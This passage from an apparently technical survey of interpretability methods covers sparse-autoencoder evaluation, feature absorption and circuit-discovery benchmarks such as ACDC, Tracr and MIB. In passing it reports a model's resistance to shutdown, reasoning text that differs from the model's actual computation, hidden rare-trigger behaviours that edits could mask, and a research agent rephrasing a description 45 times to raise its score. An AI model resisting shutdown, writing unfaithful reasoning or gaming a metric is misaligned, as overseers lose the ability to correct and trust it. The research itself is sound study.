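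The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general summary. It also did worse than the summary on whole-number division and on solving x − a = 0 for x. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation of numbers may have structure that the helix leaves out. Other researchers have proposed that language models instead do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb applied by individual neurons.

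This is the best example of a detailed algorithm carrying over from a toy model to language models, and it shows which parts carry over. A detector set to the small network's five frequencies would have found nothing, because those frequencies are specific to arithmetic modulo 113 and to one training run. A Fourier transform, which tests for any repeating pattern, found the circles. But researchers first had to suspect a repeating pattern, and they got that idea from the small model.

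#### What no small model shows

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they may change course partway through. The small networks described here answer in a single step without writing any reasoning, so they have no counterpart to a plan, a doubt or a correction. An attribution graph explains one token, so a chain of several thousand tokens would need several thousand graphs and a way to decide which of them matter.

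The written steps are useful evidence, and they helped DeepMind's researchers trace Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to a confusion about its instructions. But the steps can differ from the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard maths problem with a suggested answer, the model wrote what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the suggestion. The model that Merullo and colleagues edited had a different kind of gap. Asked to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep, it wrote out the same correct steps as before the edit, down to the final sum, and then gave 220 instead of 260. A detector tuned to recognise sound written reasoning would have passed everything up to the last number.

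### Settings that help with one target and hide another

The sheep problem was part of a wider test of what else the curvature edit removed. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
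| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The setting that separates memorised text from logical reasoning doesn't separate it from arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. Among facts, accuracy hardly changed on common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, which probably appear less often in the training data.

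The edit evidently removes anything that only a few inputs depend on, including verbatim text. It should also remove a harmful behaviour with a rare trigger. If a researcher averages over ordinary text and studies the directions that stand out, the behaviour will probably be among the flat directions they ignore. If they delete the flat directions and test the result on logic problems, the behaviour might disappear before anyone has noticed it. This remains an inference, because these experiments did not test a planted behaviour.

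*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures for following delayed generalisation without working out the whole circuit. One measures how few frequencies a layer uses, and the other measures whether each frequency leans towards a sine or a cosine. The paper finds that the first tracks progress in modular addition and the second in modular multiplication. A researcher who had tuned on addition alone would therefore have kept the wrong measure for multiplication.

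How a target is defined also affects what a detector is tuned to find. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one direction in a model's activations governs whether it reasons or relies on memory. It uses "memorisation" to mean failing to generalise to unfamiliar problems, which doesn't require reciting anything, so its claim need not conflict with the evidence that verbatim recall depends on many separate directions. But if someone tuned a detector on reasoning problems and then used it to look for copied text, it would be tuned for the wrong target.

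Attribution graphs suit multi-step answers because they follow features from layer to layer. To keep the tracing simple, Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This matters little for the Dallas question, but for induction it leaves out the main step, matching the current token to its earlier occurrence. The detector for induction heads, by contrast, measures attention but ignores the content of the features.

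The choice of text probably matters just as much, though no experiment here compares all the targets on the same texts. Random repeated tokens contain no memorised text and require no reasoning beyond copying, which makes them ideal for detecting induction but unsuitable for finding memorised passages or most reasoning. A large, varied sample of web text is sensible for training a sparse autoencoder. But a passage that occurs five times in a large model's training data may not occur in the sample at all, in which case nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a latent for it. An investigator has to run the model on the passage or its opening words to find it, which is hard for an outside auditor without access to the training data.

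## Whether scores that name no target pick out the right features

A sparse autoencoder can't learn a latent for something absent from its training text. It may also fail to learn one for a feature it trains on millions of times, because a wrong dictionary can score better than the true one.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Every input contains A, and half of the inputs also contain B. The features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. The true dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. It rebuilds every input exactly, using one latent for half of the inputs and two for the other half. A different dictionary has one latent for "A alone" and one for "A and B together". It also rebuilds every input exactly, but uses only one latent for each.

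| | True dictionary | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average total activation | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| Inputs containing A on which the latent for A is active | 100% | 50% |

The wrong dictionary scores better whether sparsity means few active latents or a low total activation. In that dictionary, the only latent that includes B's direction also includes A's, so an investigator who increased this latent to study B would strengthen A as well. The latent for A is inactive on half of the inputs that contain A, so anyone who used it to detect A would miss those inputs.

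The example depends on A and B always having the same strength. If their strengths varied independently, no single direction could reproduce every mixture, and the wrong dictionary would need a second latent or make errors. Description length also ranks the two dictionaries correctly here. To say which latents are active, a sender needs 1 bit per input with the true dictionary, since only B varies, and 2 bits with the wrong one if each latent has its own code.

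### Feature absorption

Language contains many pairs like A and B. The word "lion", for example, always begins with L. An SAE with a latent for "lion" can add the direction for "begins with L" to that latent and leave the general "begins with L" latent off whenever the word occurs. David Chanin and others described this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and called it feature absorption.

"A is for Absorption" tests SAE latents on the first letters of words because anyone can check the right answer. To find the latents for a letter, the researchers trained probes that could use only k latents and raised k one step at a time. If a second latent makes the probe much more accurate, the feature has split between two, which happened for L but hardly at all for N. They then measured how often a letter's latents failed on words beginning with it because another latent had absorbed the feature. In the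 SAEs they tested, which Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models, absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening an SAE to reduce reconstruction error, or making it sparser, could therefore make its latents worse detectors.

Absorption may not persist at every dictionary size, however. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then learn. (Peng also led the position paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.) Their example is a general feature for pets with two special cases, dogs and cats. With only one latent available for this family, an SAE learns one that responds to all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent responds to pets in general.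 With three, it can learn all three features. The general feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows, then return.

They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. In the smallest SAE for Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a single latent responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best general "a" latent responded to only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", for which the SAE had separate latents. With 131,072 latents, the best general "a" latent again responded to most of these words (95% and 93%).

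This is good evidence that a lost feature can come back, but dictionary size wasn't the only thing that changed. Peng and colleagues let the largest SAEs use 128 latents per text and the smallest only 32. When they gave the smaller SAEs the larger allowance, the dip disappeared, and they suspect that too strict a limit on active latents is the main cause of splitting. The worked example fits this explanation, because an SAE that may always use two latents does equally well with the right dictionary and the wrong one. To show that the general feature had returned, they also had to look for it, using labelled words to pick the best latent at each size.

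### Choosing how sparse the code should be

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Many papers treat it as a free choice, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and ranking SAE designs by their error at each level. Google DeepMind's team also measured its progress this way in 2024. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that ranking by these plots can place a wrong dictionary above the true one.

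The researchers generated artificial activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 11 features active at a time and some tending to occur together. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned exactly the true features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were right but others were mixtures of features, and with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The researchers also built an SAE from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned wrong latents at the same L0.

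Mixing two features in one latent can lower an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose B is present in 60% of the inputs that contain A, both have a strength of 1, and the SAE has only one latent for the pair. If that latent represents A alone, the average squared error is 0.6, all from inputs where B is present but missing from the reconstruction. If the latent also adds 0.6 of B's direction, the error falls to 0.24, even though every reconstruction is now slightly wrong. Negatively correlated features also mix, but with a minus sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component for Harry Potter.

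Training can even make a correct dictionary worse. In a test with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the true features drifted away from them when trained with an L0 of 1.8. In the larger test, lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 still led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. It therefore seems safer to start with too many active latents than too few.

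#### Finding the level without known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that requires no labels. If latents are mixtures, they will often have ingredients in common, so their directions should resemble one another more than those of clean latents do. The check averages this resemblance over all pairs of latents:

c = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here m is the number of latents and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. A researcher trains SAEs at several L0 values and looks for the lowest c. On the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

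The check is less exact in language models. For Llama 3.2 1B, c had a clear minimum, but for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was almost flat around its minimum over a wide range of L0. For both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes using the SAE's latents did best near that value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the check mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low. They note that many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse by this standard.

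This result is useful for target-free tuning because researchers can recognise one kind of bad setting without naming any feature. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed more than 100 labelled probing tasks to learn that the best level was near the bend rather than at the minimum. They think the check would be most valuable in models of proteins or chemicals, but no such tasks exist for those models, and the bend might be somewhere else.

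It also assumes that the true features have dissimilar directions. If the features for "dog" and "wolf" have similar directions, a correct dictionary would get a worse value of c than one that forced them apart. Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that this may not matter much. Among latents for the first letters of words in their Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Much of the apparent similarity between related features may therefore come from mixing.

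A single L0 may not suit every latent. In a Gemma SAE, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold, performed better at high L0. On the artificial data, their L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so training partly tuned L0. Description length is less useful for choosing L0, because it can fairly compare only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes that error.

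### Known features on a larger scale

Before researchers had large artificial datasets, they looked for known features in models they could check. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of Othello and chess. The rules determine what stands on each square after every move, so a researcher can check whether a latent corresponds to a fact about the board. But the model may represent these facts differently from the researcher's list. If a good latent tracks "my piece" and the list has "white piece" instead, the latent will look wrong.

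In the same year, Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for the IOI task from labelled properties of the sentences, and used them as a standard for judging SAEs. This test was closer to real language, but people again chose the features, so an SAE that divided up the same computation in another valid way would score badly.

Researchers know the true features of artificial activations because they generate the activations from those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the true L0, settings that nobody knows for a real model. They tested four designs. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. JumpReLU activates a latent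 only when its value exceeds a threshold. Matryoshka adds a requirement that the first few latents give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces) was about 0.67. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%.

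Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew the feature frequencies from a range of about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reproduce a large part of the data without learning the other 92%.

TopK shows that an objective naming no feature can lead to almost all the right ones. But reconstruction error didn't reflect this success in the test with unequal frequencies. TopK's explained variance was the same as that of designs that recovered far less, so it gave no reason to choose TopK from the four.

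In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more like language. They used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged about two-thirds of the features in trees, so that a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only when a more general one such as "dog" does. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

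The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its closest true feature. The score is high only if the latent responds to most inputs that contain the feature and to few others. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so the information was present in the activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered features poorly, so selecting a design by reconstruction error would have led to a bad choice. As the features overlapped more, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their F1 score fell, apparently because they used the overlaps to fit the data.

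An F1 of 0.88 is much more encouraging than a recovery rate of 7–9%, but the two studies measured different things and made different assumptions. The rarest features occur about once in 2,000 inputs in *SynthSAEBench* and about once in 300,000 in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, and random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768. Nobody knows which assumptions are closer to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present their benchmark only as a minimum requirement, since they built every feature in it as a direction.

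### When SAEs agree with one another

Researchers can check whether different SAEs find the same features even when they don't know which features to expect. A set of features that changes with the random starting point is unlikely to be a complete account of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE several times on the same data and found that the runs shared only about 30% of their features.

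Peng and colleagues think that this instability mostly affects rare features. According to their theory, an SAE with m latents reliably recovers any atom that occurs more often than some constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. As m grows, this combined frequency falls and the SAE recovers more of the common atoms. Two SAEs can therefore disagree about many rare features and still share a core of common ones.

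To find this core, they checked which directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072. They counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. About 70% of the directions matched in all five (73% for Gemini and 69% for the other model, which is based on Llama). Chance cannot explain these matches, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, whereas the directions found by principal component analysis, which are the main directions of variation in the data, matched in at most 15% of cases.

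These results make it hard to dismiss SAE features as products of chance. But agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct, because SAEs with the same objective may make the same mistake. In the worked example, any number of SAEs could agree on "A alone" and "A and B together". One of the theory's results rules this out when features occur in every combination, because the true dictionary is then the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that is equally exact must sometimes use at least twice as many latents. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, since B never occurs without A. For such pairs, Peng and colleagues prove only that a sufficiently large SAE has latents that are active on the right inputs, not that the latents' directions are right.

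The proof also guarantees fewer features than an investigator would like. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, for example, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the latents only doubles it. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more features than the proof guarantees. Peng and colleagues also assume an appropriate limit on active latents, which researchers still have to find. They have tested the theory on only two embedding models so far, and suggest testing it next on language models' internal activations.

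### Random baselines

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there is little or nothing to find, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) does. An untrained transformer has learned nothing, but it still gives the same word the same initial vector every time. An SAE can therefore have latents that respond to particular words, and a language model can describe them. Even a good description of such a latent only gives information about the text, since the network has learned nothing from training.

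Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs on trained language models. In one baseline, they gave each latent a fixed random direction and trained the rest of the SAE as usual. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they kept a random encoder fixed, so training could change only how strongly an input had to match a latent to activate it and what the latent then added to the reconstruction.

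The baseline with restricted movement came close to ordinary SAEs on most tests. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. In a test of causal editing, researchers change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and check that other facts stay the same. On this test, the baseline scored 0.78 at one setting, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they say they are criticizing the evaluation rather than judging SAEs.

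This baseline is only partly random. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the restriction. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, is trained without that restriction. The close results may therefore mean that SAEs can find real structure with only modest changes to their initial directions.

The fully fixed directions are a harder test, and some scores separate good SAEs from bad ones better than others here. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62. But a probe limited to the single best latent for each concept reached an accuracy of 0.70 with fixed random directions, the same as with a fully trained SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. Anyone who uses such scores for tuning should at least check that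 the chosen SAE clearly beats the random versions.

### What the standard benchmark rewards

Researchers usually compare SAE designs on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes several of these scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of them in three ways: whether a score stays the same when recomputed on the same SAE, whether it improves during training, and whether it agrees with known features. For the last check, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, which he helped create.

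Two of the scores did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as data in which all doctors are men. The researcher removes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as one profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

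The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. A score that ranked the SAEs perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for known concepts | 4 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |
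| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but even then it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A researcher who tuned on it might therefore reject the SAE they wanted.

Probing did best. Its most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, and its results varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated them on the same SAE. But on the artificial data, when the concept was a single feature in the dictionary, probes that could use 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score therefore could not separate good SAEs from better ones. In a comparison of four similar designs, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures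 showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs.

Chanin thinks researchers can fix much of this with more datasets and better probes. If he is right, the best way to tune an SAE without naming the target in advance will be to test it on many features that are already known. The 113 tasks don't have to include the feature an investigator hopes to find, but somebody had to label them, and results on them can show little about kinds of feature unlike any of them. Much of the evidence on sparsity, absorption and benchmarks also comes from papers that Chanin wrote or co-wrote, so independent replications would be valuable. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, a separate group, at least support his doubts about the scores.

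### Scoring the descriptions

Chanin couldn't compare the description score with known features, because artificial activations have no text to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne instead examined descriptions by hand in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They generated descriptions of the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi bases each description on passages that activate the latent and scores the description by detection and fuzzing, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues.

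Of the 50 descriptions, 19 were judged inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The other seven described the inputs that activate a latent, when the latent seemed to be defined by its effect on the output. For instance, one latent appears to prepare the model to write a word related to applications. The passages that activate it may have little in common, since what matters is the word that comes next. An explainer given only those passages will still describe a pattern in them, and the description will be wrong.

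Parkhamchuk and Payne then built a research agent that could test its guesses on new sentences and turn a latent up to see what the model wrote. On 27 latents, the agent's descriptions scored 80.9% for detection and 76.5% for fuzzing, slightly below Delphi's 85.1% and 78.8%. Descriptions written by interpretability researchers with similar tools scored only 58.0% and 58.9%. Yet the human descriptions were better by the standards Parkhamchuk and Payne had set, which included accuracy about weak activations and about the latents' effects.

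Individual cases suggest why. For one latent, Delphi's description was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% for detection. A person's fuller description, which noted that the latent also responds to "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For the latent related to applications, the person's description of its effect scored 55%, while Delphi's description of its inputs scored 85.5%. Strong activations often show a simple pattern, but they make up less than 2% of the total. Covering the rest requires qualifications, which make a description harder for the scoring model to apply.

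Parkhamchuk and Payne see the low human scores as weak evidence that the SAE sets a ceiling, because many latents are too mixed for any short description. They did find that latents active on a wide variety of tokens were harder to describe, whichever method they used. But a faulty scorer would explain the examples at least as well. The sample is small, the same modest model (Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring, and the researchers judged the human descriptions by criteria they had chosen themselves. Latents with known meanings, like the artificial neurons used to test MAIA, would help distinguish bad latents from bad scores.

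When such a score guided the search, the agent's descriptions became more like Delphi's as the researchers revised its instructions, because such descriptions scored well. In one case it rephrased a description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating the latent further. It rarely used its tool for turning latents up, since describing an effect on the output didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. The "intervention" score that Paulo and colleagues proposed would reward descriptions of such effects, but whoever tunes the agent would first have to suspect that some latents are defined by what they do to the output.

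## Whether tuning on known circuits works for unknown ones

Circuit discovery has an advantage over sparse autoencoder training because researchers can tune a search on reference circuits, which others have already traced by hand. The tuned search is useful for an untraced behaviour only if its settings also suit that behaviour and the score guiding it still ranks better circuits above worse ones.

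### How ACDC prunes a model

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work researchers had been doing by hand into three steps and automates only the third, with an algorithm called ACDC. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of success. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they patch one part after another to find out which ones matter.

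The algorithm treats the model as a graph whose connections carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. It also needs a second set of prompts in which the behaviour is absent. For IOI, these are sentences with three unrelated names. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. It takes the component nearest the output and picks one connection leading into it.
2. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a prompt in the second set.
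3. It measures how far the predictions now differ from those of the full model.
4. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold τ, it removes the connection, which means leaving the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the original signal.
5. It repeats this for the component's other connections, then moves back to the next component until it reaches the input.

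The usual measure of difference is the KL divergence. If the full model G gives word w the probability G(w) and the pruned model H gives it H(w), then

D(G‖H) = Σ G(w) · ln(G(w)/H(w)), summed over all words w

ACDC removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold, τ. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%, and τ is 0.0575, a value that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI. Cutting connection A lowers "Mary" to 70% and raises the divergence from 0 to 0.026, so ACDC removes A. Cutting B as well lowers "Mary" to 60% and raises the divergence by another 0.066, so ACDC keeps B. If the two effects add up, testing B first would have removed B and kept A. The order of testing is therefore another setting, and Conmy and colleagues report one task in which it changed the result.

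Small changes to ACDC's rule can also affect how well it recovers a circuit. Barez and colleagues say ACDC keeps a connection if cutting it changes the score by at least τ in either direction, whereas under the original rule only a rise in divergence counts. When Conmy and colleagues applied the either-direction rule to the logit difference, it recovered the IOI circuit less well than their other versions.

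### What the first reference circuits could settle

At τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published IOI circuit. On the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

These results are for particular thresholds, so to judge the method as a whole, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds. At each one, they measured the share of the reference circuit's connections that ACDC found and the share of other connections it wrongly kept. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the method's accuracy. An area of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest, while guessing would give 0.5.

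The table shows ACDC's results for two measures of difference and two kinds of replacement signal. In the docstring task, a four-layer model fills in variable names in a Python function's documentation. The last two tasks use small transformers that researchers compiled from programs, and KL divergence doesn't apply to these models.

| Task | KL divergence, signals from other prompts | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own measure, signals from other prompts | Task's own measure, zeros |
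|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Compiled: share of "x" | – | – | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | – | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The best choice carries over among the three language tasks. KL divergence with signals from other prompts is the best column for all three, so a researcher who tuned on any one of them would have chosen it. Its lead on the docstring task is tiny, though, and Conmy and colleagues elsewhere describe the task's own measure as the better one there. Someone who tuned on the compiled programs would instead have chosen zeros, which recovered both circuits perfectly, and would then have done no better than guessing on IOI.

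The area under the curve also doesn't show which threshold to use. Researchers can draw the curve only if they already know the correct circuit, so they have to pick a threshold for a new task without the curve. Conmy and colleagues show circuits at different thresholds for different tasks, such as 0.0575 for IOI and 0.095 for docstrings.

Matching a reference circuit can be the wrong aim even when one exists. The published docstring circuit has 37 connections, and ACDC returned a very similar one with 34 at a threshold of 0.095. Both circuits fail at the task when run by themselves. The full model gives the right variable name a logit 0.48 higher than the wrong ones, but the difference is −1.6 for the published circuit and −1.7 for ACDC's. At a threshold of 0.005, ACDC returned 258 connections and the difference was 0.58, much closer to the full model's. Tuning the threshold to reproduce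 the published circuit would therefore have ruled out the setting that reproduced the model's behaviour.

Conmy and colleagues expect published circuits to contain unnecessary connections and to lack some important ones. On the docstring task, ACDC found a head that the circuit's discoverers added only later, and left out two of their heads that were irrelevant to these prompts. A comparison with the original list would have counted all three as mistakes. On IOI, ACDC found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds, along with several heads outside the published circuit, and nobody could say for certain whether those heads were errors.

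One of their checks works without any reference circuit. They shuffled a network's weights, which destroys whatever circuit it had learned, and ran the searches again. Two competing methods could still improve their scores on the shuffled network, especially when they used zeros as replacements, which suggests these methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist. A researcher can run this check on a new task, but it shows only that a method responds to something the network has learned.

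### Circuits known by construction

If researchers build the circuit into the model themselves, the reference cannot contain errors. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the letters a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

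Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and computes which values each variable can take. It translates operations on single positions, such as "is this letter an x?", into multilayer perceptrons, and operations that combine positions, such as averaging, into attention heads. It then assigns these parts to layers in the right order, gives every variable its own dimensions in the model's activations, and writes out the weights. The example needs 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and two for the variables that the program calculates.

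In a compiled model, each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition and most of the weights are zero. This probably explains why zeros worked so well as replacement signals in ACDC's tests. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a compression that forces the variables to share dimensions. The example program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. But a compressed sorting program reached almost perfect accuracy by storing each item's target position in a different form from Tracr's, so the original program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method rather than a full validation.

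In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that Tracr's networks are too unrealistic for tuning circuit methods, so they train ordinary networks to follow a circuit they have chosen. For example, in the program that calculates the share of "x" in a text, replacing the answer to "is this letter an x?" with the answer from another text changes the output predictably. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new network, then train the network so that swapping that component's activations changes the output in the same way.

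With this training alone, components outside the circuit can also learn to influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the activations of those components as well, and penalised the network if its output changed. They continued training until the network passed both kinds of test on every example in a separate validation set. The weights of the resulting networks look much more like those of normally trained ones. *InterpBench* contains 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified IOI circuit.

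On 16 of these networks, ACDC recovered the circuits clearly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two methods. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. It did no better than EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradients over several points between the two inputs.

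Part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection, and this would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. A researcher who chose ACDC over subnetwork probing because of these results might be adapting to a peculiarity of the test models. The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task, so they have too few features to show superposition. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, even components outside the circuits affected the output. They suggest that the built-in circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately, though they note that many researchers consider this kind of replacement unreliable.

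### Tasks chosen because nobody had studied them

If methods improve mainly on IOI, the improvement may be specific to IOI. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two well-studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, with two that researchers had hardly examined: simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school-level science questions. GPT-2 Small gets only 6% of the colour questions and 3% of the science questions right, so researchers also need other models to study these tasks, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 92% and 79–93% right.

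Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by testing each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. At each size they calculate faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component's signal replaced. A circuit with f = 1 reproduces the full model's logit difference, and one with f = 0 does no better than ∅. Their first score is the area under f across all circuit sizes, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between f and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full model. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and f rises to 1.2, the first score improves but the second gets worse. Scoring across all sizes makes comparisons between methods fairer, but anyone who wants one circuit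 for a new task still has to choose its size.

The formula also depends on the replacement signals. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If the signals come from sentences with unrelated names, m(∅) might be 0, and f is 0.75. If they come from sentences where the two names swap roles, m(∅) might be −4, and the same circuit output gives f = 0.88. In practice the circuit's output would change too, because its components would receive different inputs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already found that measured faithfulness changes with how researchers replace signals. Mueller and colleagues therefore use one fixed replacement prompt for every example. This makes the results comparable, but it doesn't show that the chosen replacement is the right one.

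For each task, users receive separate examples for finding circuits, tuning and testing, while Mueller and colleagues keep a further test set private. The private IOI set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public tests, which guards against settings that work only on particular sentences. But users can tune on all four tasks, so a good result doesn't show that a method tuned on IOI would work on science questions.

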